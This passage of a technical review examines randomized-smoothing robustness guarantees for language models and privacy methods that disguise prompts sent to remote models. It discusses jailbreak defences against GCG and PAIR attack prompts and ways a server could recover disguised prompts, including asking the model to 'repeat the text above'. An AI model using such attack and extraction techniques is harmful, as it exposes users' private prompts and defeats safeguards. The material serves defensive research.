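2. The program makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet, nearby embeddings and specialist word lists.
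3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The model answers the remaining copies, and the program calculates a certified radius from the votes.

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and 2,000 examples from each dataset, and also applied the shortening stage to the rival methods. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words.

| Method | GSM8K | SST-2 | AG News |
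|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 0.80 | 1.24 | 2.78 |
| SelfDenoise | 0.92 | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.05 | 1.51 | 3.38 |
| CluCERT | 1.16 | 1.58 | 3.51 |

Under every method, the radius on GSM8K is about a third of that on AG News. This is probably because GSM8K answers, like those on SST-2, depend on a few words whose information isn't repeated elsewhere in the text. Wang, Jin and colleagues suggest that SST-2 sentences are short and depend on a few emotional words. The reasoning steps are a less likely cause, because SST-2 also has low values and needs no arithmetic. The GSM8K prompt also told GPT-3.5 to return only the final number, so errors couldn't build up over written steps.

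The averages also hide large differences between problems. A radius is a whole number, so an average of 0.80 means at least 20% of the GSM8K problems had no certified change. The true share is probably higher, because the standard deviation was 1.08. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) sets out the usual definition, which counts a wrong answer as a radius of zero. A low average can therefore reflect low accuracy as well as a fragile vote.

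### Whether the proof holds for synonyms

CluCERT's proof follows the derivation above, including the step in which both texts produce the same copy once the changed words are hidden. That step holds if every hidden word is replaced by the same marker, but fails if hidden words are replaced by their synonyms.

Suppose an attacker changes "packs" to "boxes", and a copy hides that position. The program fills it with a synonym of "boxes", such as "crates". In the matching copy of the original text, it fills the position with a synonym of "packs", such as "bundles". The two copies differ even though neither contains "packs" or "boxes". The change can therefore affect every copy, so Δ no longer limits how many votes it can alter.

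The formal definition in *CluCERT* avoids this problem because it fills each gap using only the remaining text. But the method as described looks up synonyms of the hidden words. In an example from Wang, Jin and colleagues, "flights" becomes "travel" and "concern" becomes "care". SelfDenoise isn't affected, because its model fills the gaps from the surviving words alone. SAFER uses synonyms but, as Zeng and colleagues point out, assumes the defender knows the attacker's synonym lists. If "packs" and "boxes" had the same list of possible replacements, hiding either word would produce the same range of copies.

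Three other features weaken CluCERT's guarantee:

- **The grouping stage changes the sample.** If copies keep 6 of 20 words, about 300 of 1,000 copies keep a given changed word. If the program then discards 400 of the others, the changed word is in half the remaining copies, although Δ is still 0.30 in the formula.
- **The radius applies to the shortened text.** An attacker edits the full text, and one changed word could alter the ranking and so change which other words survive. Four of the six sample prompts for the ranking ask about sentiment or emotion, which is an odd criterion for "6" or "a third".
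- **The formula multiplies Δ by a factor estimated from *p*.** This is the same shortcut as in RanMASK, with the same weakness against an attacker who chooses the position.

The published radii are therefore better read as estimates of how stable the votes are than as proofs. If the GSM8K radii were valid for arbitrary replacements, an average above 1 would mean that the smoothed model often gives the same answer when a number in the problem changes. That would be a flaw, because changing a number usually changes the correct answer.

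### The guarantee from Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the guarantee depends on the length of a change and not on the number of words. With two possible answers, Cohen and colleagues derive the radius as follows:

1. Suppose that a share *p* of the noisy copies gives the right answer, and an attacker shifts the input by a vector δ.
2. Only the noise along the direction of δ matters for the worst case. In that direction, it has standard deviation σ.
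3. The worst possible model answers correctly up to a boundary at right angles to δ and wrongly beyond it. For this model to be right on a share *p* of the copies, the boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations from the original input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.
4. The attacker's shift moves all the copies ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards the boundary. The share of right answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ).
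5. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

The result holds for any model, and without further information about the model no larger radius is possible.

In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, replacing "packs" with "bundles" moved an embedding by a distance of 1. If 95% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.645, so σ must be 1/1.645, or about 0.61, to cover the swap. The table compares this with milder noise, also assuming 95% agreement.

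| σ | Length of the noise on each word | Certified radius | Share of a one-word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 0.0156 | 1.0 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 0.11 | 7 | 0.18 | 18% |
| 0.61 | 39 | 1.0 | 100% |

In the last row, the noise is 39 times as long as the embedding. In a vocabulary of 128,000 words, if all the other embeddings were at right angles to that of "packs", about 16,000 of them would be closer to the noisy vector than the embedding of "packs" is. With that much noise, the model could hardly reach 95% agreement on a word problem unless it ignored the text. Noise mild enough to leave the reasoning intact can guarantee robustness only to a small fraction of the change made by swapping one word.

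The more dimensions an embedding has, the more noise the defender must add. Random noise is mild because it spreads over thousands of directions, but the guarantee has to cover an attacker who puts the entire change into one, so the noise must be strong in all of them. At 95% agreement, the noise on each word must be √*d*/1.645 times as long as the change it covers, where *d* is the number of dimensions. This is 17 times in 768 dimensions and 39 times in 4,096. Two swaps of length 1 in different positions have a combined length of √2, so covering both requires noise of σ = 0.86.

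Higher agreement raises the radius only slightly, because the defender has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all agree, the defender can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 2.75σ. If 10 copies all agree, that lower limit falls to 0.74 and the radius to 0.65σ.

Cohen and colleagues also used noise much larger than the changes they certified against. This can work for large images because their content stays recognisable under stronger noise than the content of small images does. Even so, accuracy on photographs fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0. In text, other words can sometimes make up for a damaged one. In the pens problem, "remain" can make up for "gives away", but nothing else gives the size of a pack.

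Hiding words and adding noise thus face the same difficulty, because a guarantee that covers any one-word change requires copies of the input from which a model can't reliably recover any particular word. Gaussian noise can also certify changes smaller than a word, but these matter little against an attacker who can only send text, because even the smallest possible edit replaces one token's embedding with another's.

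A defence that uses both methods can't simply combine their guarantees. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study filters that judge a text and an image together. They show that an attack can stay within the certified radius for each part and still change the joint decision, and they derive a combined guarantee. They also tested a defence that hides random parts of both inputs, using memes whose text and image are harmless separately but hateful together. It certified none of these memes, however much of each input it kept. As in a word problem, the right decision depended on a combination of parts, so hiding either one removed information the filter needed.

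### Character noise and embedding noise against jailbreaks

A defence without a guarantee can still stop many real attacks. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and gets the model's response to each. A separate check classifies each response as a successful jailbreak or not, and the defence returns a response from the majority group. The paper describes the loss in normal performance as "small, though non-negligible".

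SmoothLLM does have a guarantee, but it rests on the assumption that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of the attacker's text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. The success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and never quite reached zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 · exp(−0.376*k*) + 0.013,

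by which 6 changed characters bring it below 5%. They replace the original assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with at most a small probability ε after *k* changes. The resulting guarantee is about whether the attack fails. It doesn't ensure that the model gives a correct answer to an honest question.

Adding more character noise isn't always safer. When Ji and colleagues tested one attack and raised the rate of changed characters from 10% to 30%, the share of harmful prompts that the model recognised and refused fell from 86% to 24%. The model often replied that it didn't understand the request, which they didn't count as a refusal. Hiding 30% of the words instead gave a share of 86%, and SelfDenoise gave 100%.

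Hase and colleagues call their embedding defence RESTA. It takes the vote over 10 noisy copies for only the first 20 tokens of the response. The model then writes the rest from those tokens and the prompt without noise. To test whether the embeddings matter, they also built an otherwise identical version that changes characters instead of embeddings.

They measured two kinds of cost. AlpacaEval gives the share of responses that GPT-4o prefers to a set of reference responses, adjusted for length. IFEval gives the share of prompts on which a response follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. These are the results for Vicuna-13B, a model from 2023, against two collections of jailbreak prompts known as GCG and PAIR:

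| Prompts | Defence | Successful attacks | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | none | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24% |
| | RESTA with character noise | 44% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| PAIR | none | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| | RESTA with character noise | 63.4% | 46.1% | 32.3% |
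| | RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

On the GCG prompts, RESTA with embedding noise at σ = 0.8 has the same IFEval score as RESTA with character noise, but 9% of the attacks succeed instead of 44%. On the PAIR prompts, embedding noise at σ = 0.4 is better on all three measures. On a third collection, 44% of the attacks succeed with embedding noise and 73% with character noise, and embedding noise again has the better AlpacaEval score.

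The comparison with SmoothLLM is less clear because the two defences differ in several ways. SmoothLLM generates each response entirely from a damaged prompt, while RESTA returns to the clean prompt after 20 tokens. The character version of RESTA scores almost 20 points higher than SmoothLLM on AlpacaEval, so much of RESTA's advantage there probably comes from returning to the clean prompt and from using different character noise.

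These results suggest that embedding noise is a better defence than typing errors, but they don't show that it is better than synonyms, which usually don't break words into rare tokens. Hase and colleagues tested fixed prompts that attackers had prepared for undefended models, so attacks could succeed more often if the attacker takes the defence into account. They chose the type and level of noise separately for each attack, but a real defender has to choose before knowing which attack will come.

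The noise in the table is also different from the Gaussian noise discussed so far. It runs along each embedding's own direction:

*e* becomes *e* + *z* · *e*/‖*e*‖,

where *z* is a single random number with standard deviation σ. This makes the vector longer or shorter but leaves it pointing the same way, unless *z* is below −‖*e*‖ and reverses it. For an embedding of length 1, σ = 1.0 would reverse it 16% of the time. Hase and colleagues chose this type in the hope that the direction carries the meaning.

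Ordinary Gaussian noise also reduced GCG attacks, at σ between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with 0.2 to 1.2 for noise along the embedding. Most of this difference disappears when the noise is measured by its total length. Vicuna-13B's embeddings have 5,120 dimensions, so ordinary noise at those levels has a length of about 0.7 to 2.9, while noise along the embedding has a typical length of σ.

Protection still makes the model considerably worse at following instructions. At σ = 1.0, IFEval falls from 47% to 27.5%, which means the model follows the instructions on about two-fifths fewer prompts. AlpacaEval falls less. At σ = 0.8, it drops by only 3.8 points, while IFEval drops by 15.6. A response can be fluent and generally helpful but miss an exact requirement. Arithmetic probably resembles IFEval more than AlpacaEval in this respect, because a model that overlooks "a third" can still write a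 convincing but wrong solution.

Hase and colleagues report no test of multi-step reasoning. A good GSM8K score for RESTA would be hard to interpret, because the model sees the question without noise after generating the first 20 tokens, and most of a long chain of thought comes after that point. Such a score could show that the defence is practical for users with arithmetic problems, but not that a model can work through a whole problem with noise in its embeddings.

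## Private prompts: replacing words compared with transforming embeddings

A user's device can hide a prompt from the company running a remote model by replacing words and sending ordinary text, or by looking up the embeddings itself, altering them and sending the vectors. Researchers usually assume the server is "honest but curious", meaning it runs the model correctly but keeps whatever it receives and tries to reconstruct the prompt. With either method, the model works from the disguised prompt throughout, whereas the jailbreak defence by Hase and colleagues returns to the clean prompt after 20 tokens.

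### Drawing a substitute by distance

*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to replace words under a formal privacy guarantee. One draws a substitute from a set of candidates, giving a higher probability to words closer to the original. The other adds noise to the word's embedding and outputs the word nearest to the result.

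Both can satisfy the same guarantee. Let *d*(*x*, *x*′) be the distance between the embeddings of two words, and *M*(*x*) the word that the program outputs for *x*. For all words *x* and *x*′ and every possible output *y*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)) · Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *y*].

The privacy parameter ε limits how much the output can reveal about the original word. Suppose "packs" and "bundles" are a distance of 1 apart. With ε = 1, no output is more than 2.7 times as likely for one word as for the other, so the server can't easily tell which the user wrote. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is hardly any protection. The values add up over a text. Replacing all 24 words of the pens problem, each at ε = 3, gives a total of 72.

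A program that draws substitutes for a word *x* directly can give each candidate *y* a weight of exp(−ε·*d*(*x*, *y*)/2) and draw it with probability proportional to that weight. Replacing *x* with *x*′ changes each weight by at most a factor of e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)/2), and changes the sum of the weights by at most the same factor. The probability of drawing *y* therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)), as the guarantee requires.

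For example, "packs" might stay unchanged or be replaced by "bundles" at a distance of 1, "boxes" at 1.2 or the unrelated "clouds" at 1.4. With ε = 2, it stays unchanged 52% of the time and becomes "clouds" 13% of the time. With ε = 6, it stays unchanged 92% of the time.

The odds change with a full vocabulary, because unrelated words far outnumber synonyms. If 100,000 unrelated words are all 1.4 away, then at ε = 16 "packs" stays in place 42% of the time, becomes an unrelated word 58% of the time, and becomes "bundles" about once in 7,000 draws. Some methods therefore restrict the candidates to a short list of suitable words. Without such a list, word-level sanitising may rarely produce near-synonyms.

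### Rounding a noisy vector to a word

Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, set out the noise-based method in detail:

1. Look up the word's embedding, which has *n* dimensions.
2. Draw a random direction.
3. Draw a length from a gamma distribution with shape *n* and scale 1/ε, so that the average length is *n*/ε.
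4. Add a vector of that length and direction to the embedding.
5. Find the word whose embedding is nearest to the result, and send that word.

The last step hides the noisy vector from the server but also turns a gradual change into an abrupt one. A vector with only a little noise rounds back to the original word. The table shows approximate results for the earlier example of embeddings with 4,096 dimensions and length 1. It assumes 128,000 unrelated words whose embeddings are at right angles to that of "packs".

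| ε | Average length of the noise | Chance that the word changes | Chance that "bundles" is nearer than "packs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 400 | 10 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 14 | 41% | 1% |
| 200 | 20 | 90% | 6% |

At ε = 500, the method nearly always returns "packs" unchanged, so it hides almost nothing. At ε = 200, it usually changes the word, but seldom to "bundles". If it replaces "a third" with an unrelated phrase, the fraction is missing from the problem.

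Carpentier and colleagues found the same behaviour in real embeddings when they repeated an influential 2020 experiment. They sanitised the word "encryption" 1,000 times with ε = 19. An exact search for the nearest word returned "encryption" 995 times, and the exceptions included "slosberg" and "snubbing". A faster, approximate search returned "encryption" only 315 times, most often replacing it with "encrypted". Only the approximate search reproduced the published results, so the apparent privacy may have come from errors in the search.

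They adopted a correction that ranks the neighbours of the word found in step 5 and draws one with probability proportional to exp(−ε · rank). As printed, this rule has almost no effect at such values of ε, because at ε = 19 the second-ranked word is about 180 million times less likely to be drawn than the first. The working program presumably scales the ranks differently.

Sanitising a text can leave private details exposed while corrupting details needed for reasoning. In one sample at ε = 100, "Emily Carter" became "Rachel guiName", but the street address was unchanged, so the server's operator could still find the house. A birthday also changed from April 12 to April 13, which would make a calculation with the date wrong. At ε = 35, the whole text was gibberish.

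### Sending the vectors without rounding

If the device skips the rounding, the model receives the noisy vector, and a small shift should do little harm. But the server has the same embedding table, so it can do the rounding itself by looking up the nearest word for every vector. The main argument counts passing the nearest-word test as a reason to expect intact reasoning, but an eavesdropper with the same table can read any vector that passes. Mild random noise can therefore preserve the reasoning only if it leaves the prompt readable.

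*Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the same method with and without rounding. A program writes several false endings for the user's prompt, adds noise to the true and false versions, and sends them in random order. On two classification tasks with BERT, rounding changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 91.1% to 90.6% on the first and from 90.4% to 91.3% on the second. Without any protection, accuracy was 92.0% and 91.4%.

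The noise may have been too weak to change many words. On real user requests, Qwen3-32B had the same accuracy (72.6%) and quality rating (4.716 out of 5) with and without protection. The simplest explanation is that the model received the original words in both cases, and that the false endings provided the privacy.

### OSNIP's disguised vectors

To hide a prompt in its vectors, a tool has to move them far from the original words and still get the same response from the model. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, look for such vectors in what they call the "obfuscated semantic null space". Let *h* be the original embedding, *z* the disguised one, and *f* the network's probabilities for the next token. A vector *z* belongs to this space if it meets two conditions:

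- *f*(*z*) differs from *f*(*h*) by no more than a set tolerance.
- |cos(*h*, *z*)| ≤ *m* for a small *m*, so that *z* is nearly at right angles to *h*.

A network that used only the first of two numbers would give the same output for *h* = (1, 1) and *z* = (1, −1), two vectors of the same length at right angles to each other. Real networks have no direction that they always ignore, so Cao and colleagues train a small program, the encryptor, to find suitable changes for each input. They prove that vectors like *z* exist if enough directions preserve the output, but they don't prove that this condition holds, so the case for OSNIP depends on its experiments.

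The encryptor also takes a secret key *k*, which differs between users. Its training minimises

KL(*f*(*h*) ‖ *f*(*z*)) + λ₁ · max(0, |cos(*h*, *z*)| − *m*) + λ₂ · max(0, *c* − ‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's predictions change. The second penalises vectors that still point in the original direction. The third penalises *z*₁ and *z*₂, disguises of the same embedding under two different keys, if they are less than *c* apart. The program then rescales *z* to the length of *h*.

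OSNIP makes large changes to embeddings, in trained directions. A vector with the same length as "packs" and at right angles to it is 1.41 times that length away. In the example where "bundles" is at a distance of 1, OSNIP would move the embedding further than the word swap does. As a control, Cao and colleagues added random noise of the same length as OSNIP's change. In the model's later layers, the internal vectors became similar to the undisturbed ones again with OSNIP, but not with the noise. OSNIP's success therefore comes from the trained directions, and the mild effect of small random noise can't explain it.

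### A claim about multi-step reasoning

Cao and colleagues come closest to stating the main argument. They write that OSNIP does better than word-level methods because "even near-synonym substitutions can break the cues that support multi-step reasoning", a problem they say OSNIP avoids by working in the continuous embedding space. Their experiments don't test whether word swaps harm reasoning by breaking these cues.

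The experiments used twelve benchmarks. Ten require choosing a label or an answer, and the other two measure text prediction and summarising. GSM8K isn't among them, and none scores a written chain of thought. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B with three word-level methods and OSNIP. The last column gives the share of tokens for which the original word was among the ten nearest to the disguised one.

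| Method | Average of ten tasks | MMLU | SST-2 | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 81.8% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Cape | 52.2% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 32.5% or 57.8% |
| DYNTEXT | 42.8% | 23.8% | 53.0% | 76.1% |
| InferDPT | 36.2% | 24.9% | 49.3% | 62.2% |
| OSNIP | 74.8% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 0% |

(The paper gives two different recovery figures for Cape.)

The word-level methods do much worse on both privacy and accuracy. With DYNTEXT, the server can recover about three-quarters of the tokens, but the model does no better than guessing on MMLU. A rough calculation for the pens problem shows how this can happen. If each word has a 76% chance of surviving, "6", "4" and "third" all survive only 44% of the time, although the server still receives most of the text.

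These losses aren't specific to multi-step reasoning, though. On Qwen3-32B, Cape kept about 60% of the model's advantage over guessing on SST-2, PIQA and a set of easy science questions. It kept 16% on both MMLU and HellaSwag, even though HellaSwag only requires the model to choose a plausible continuation. Difficulty may matter, but the number of reasoning steps doesn't obviously explain these differences.

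The substitutes were also not always near-synonyms. After Cape changed words in a news story about a dog in Washington State, a model's summary described a bear in North Carolina. After DYNTEXT's changes, the summary was about COVID-19. The comparison also puts InferDPT at a disadvantage, since it relies on a second model on the user's device to repair the reply. With that repair, its summaries had slightly more word overlap with the reference than unprotected ones did.

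The evidence that OSNIP preserves reasoning is also limited. Cao and colleagues describe the similarity of the internal vectors during generation as a sign of stable reasoning, but they measured it on one prompt and 16 generated tokens. A solution to the pens problem could easily take more than 16 tokens.

### A transform for Qwen3.8-27B

In *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (October 2026), Roopa and Roopa tested a similar transform on a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a 55.6-million-parameter network to alter the embeddings. The objective closely resembles OSNIP's, but the method uses no secret key. They make the more general point that redacting a prompt changes the question and so can change the answer, but they do not claim that synonyms break reasoning.

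On 1,490 MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, as 68 right answers became wrong and 45 wrong answers became right. Most of the new errors were on questions where the model's top two options had close raw scores. Among answers that had been right, 40% became wrong when the gap between those scores was less than 0.5, compared with only 3 of 597 when it was at least 4.

After training, they also weakened the transform by mixing the altered vectors with the originals. A token counts as hidden if the word nearest to its vector is no longer the original.

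| Share of the altered vector | Tokens hidden | Right answers that became wrong (of 1,226) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.1% | 68 |
| 80% | 1.1% | 48 |
| 50% | 0% | 33 |

At half strength, every word was still recognisable, so the prompts had no privacy even by the weakest test, yet 2.7% of the right answers became wrong. Gains on other questions may have offset some of this small loss. As with the attacks in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, an answer could change even when the words stayed recognisable.

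MMLU scores a single letter per question. In a pilot with free-text answers, 3 of 70 right answers became wrong, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Roopa and Roopa report no GSM8K score either, and none seems to exist for any embedding transform or word-level sanitiser discussed here. The central comparison, between the two approaches' multi-step accuracy at equal privacy, is therefore still missing.

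### Recovering the prompt

The share of hidden tokens says little about privacy against a determined attacker. Roopa and Roopa broke their own transform with a short procedure:

1. The attacker runs a copy of the transform on texts of its own choice and subtracts the original embeddings from the altered ones.
2. It finds the 64 directions that account for most of these differences.
3. It removes those directions from the vectors that the user sent.
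4. It looks up the nearest word for each remaining vector.

On 96 short prompts, 59.7% of the content tokens counted as hidden under the nearest-word test, but the attack recovered all 2,794 of them. The transform can alter the embeddings in at most 1,024 of their 5,120 dimensions. Removing 64 directions took out the disguise and left the words easy to tell apart. The attacker doesn't need the user's own copy of the transform, because an attack prepared on one trained version worked on every other version tested.

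OSNIP's key defends against this kind of attack. When Cao and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the encryptor, the attacker recovered 100% of the tokens from a version without a key. When the encryptor used keys, the attacker recovered every token with the right key and none with a wrong one. Even without the key, an attack on the model's internal vectors did better than the nearest-word search. On Qwen3-32B, it recovered 7% to 18% of the tokens, depending on the layer, not counting common words such as "the" and "is".

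The server may have an easier way to read the prompt. The remote model can respond to the disguised vectors without a key, so the server could append an instruction such as "repeat the text above" and run the model again. An encryptor that lets the model summarise a document might well let it quote the document too. Neither paper reports testing this attack, so how well it would work is unknown.

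The reply can also reveal the prompt, because the server has the reply in plain text. This is a particular problem for a chain of thought, which usually restates the question's facts. If the model writes "4 packs of 6 make 24 pens", that reveals what Ana bought, however well the device disguised the input.

Word-level sanitising also leaves context from which language models can infer some of the original meaning, as Meisenbacher and colleagues found. A model that can work out from the rest of the prompt that "clouds of 6" should be "packs of 6" can solve the problem, but the server can make the same inference. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, prove under their definitions that a weighted sum of lost privacy and lost usefulness can't fall below a positive constant. The constant depends on the problem, so the theorem doesn't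 determine how much privacy or usefulness must be lost in a particular case.

### Accuracy and recovery side by side

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of protection on Qwen2.5-14B in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* and measured how much text an attacker could recover. SANTEXT and RANTEXT replace words, and SGT transforms embeddings. The researchers' own method, AloePri, disguises the model's weights as well as the prompt. The last column gives the result of the most successful attack.

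| Method | MMLU | PIQA | IFEval | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 77.5% | 77.1% | – |
| SANTEXT | 51.1% | 49.7% | 57.5% | 62.9% |
| RANTEXT | 37.8% | 18.3% | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| SGT | 30.3% | 26.1% | 34.7% | 98.6% |
| AloePri | 80.6% | 75.2% | 79.5% | 13.5% |

SGT, the embedding method, did worse than SANTEXT in every column. Lin and colleagues had to rebuild SGT from its published description, so the original might do better. Each PIQA question has two options, so scores of 18% and 26% suggest that the models often failed to give a valid answer.

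The amount of noise can matter more than whether it is applied to words or embeddings. DP-Forward, which adds random noise to embeddings, kept 93.6% accuracy on SST-2 in tests by Lin and colleagues, but an attacker could recover 77% of the tokens. Liu and colleagues used a different model and privacy setting and measured 51.7% on the same task, about the level of guessing. On the requests to Qwen3-32B, they measured 21.4% accuracy with DP-Forward and 37% to 44% with three word-replacing methods. They had adapted the rival methods to their own set-up, and equal values of ε don't guarantee equal protection. Even so, the results show that sending vectors doesn't in itself reduce accuracy less than replacing words.

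AloePri shows that replacing words isn't always harmful either. The user's device gives every token in the vocabulary a new number according to a secret list. It then reorders the model's embedding table and output layer to match, and disguises the other weights with noise and matrix operations. The server sees only the substitute numbers in both the prompt and the reply. Every word changes, but the repeated "packs" still gets the same number both times, and that number has nearly the same meaning in the altered model as "packs" had in the original.

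On HumanEval, the closest to a multi-step test in these papers, AloePri lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 98.8% to 97.0%, a difference of three programs. The most successful attack reported for that model recovered about 20% of the tokens. AloePri works only if the user can obtain the model's weights and the provider agrees to run the disguised copy.

Embedding transforms also need the provider's cooperation. Some services accept only text, so Liu and colleagues round their vectors to words for them. To train its encryptor, OSNIP needs a trusted third party that can compute gradients through the provider's model. Anyone can do this with an open model, but the company behind a closed model would have to grant access.

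### Replacing only what is secret

Text-based tools can avoid much of the damage by leaving most words alone. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) first labels the sensitive items in a prompt by type, such as name, age or salary. If the answer depends only on an item's format, as with a credit card number, it encrypts the item into another of the same format. If the answer depends on the item's value, as with an age or a salary, it substitutes a random value that is likely to be close to the original. When the reply arrives, the user's device restores the original items.

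With the same key, the encryption always gives the same result for the same item. If an account number occurs twice, both copies become the same new number, so the model can still link them to one account. Replacing "packs" with "bundles" at only one mention would remove this kind of cue.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o translated sanitised prompts into German nearly as well as the originals. Accuracy was 100% on tasks that required finding information in supplied documents. For questions about long texts, answers based on the sanitised text had a similarity of 0.934 to those based on the original. Sanitising also largely preserved answer quality in financial conversations with several questions, which are closer to multi-step reasoning.

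Replacing words works best when the secrets and the cues are different words. In the pens problem, the program could rename Ana without changing any quantity or operation. But suppose the number of packs is the secret, and the program changes 4 to 5. A model that reasons perfectly will answer 20, and restoring the 4 wherever the number of packs appears in the reply won't turn 20 into 16. To correct the answer, the device would have to work out how it depends on the number of packs, which means solving much of the problem itself. The program also protects only items that are sensitive on their own, so a combination of harmless details can still identify someone.

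*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes scrambling individual characters and letting the remote model restore the text. The model can easily restore common words from their letters and context, but not rare names. Numbers would probably also be hard to restore, since nothing in the pens problem would help the model recover a scrambled "6".

Changing a prompt's text can still be compatible with multi-step work, at least when enough of the task's information remains. In *PAAC* (2026), a program on the user's device sanitises prompts for a cloud-based agent that plans and calls tools over several steps. The agent's accuracy stayed stable across privacy levels.
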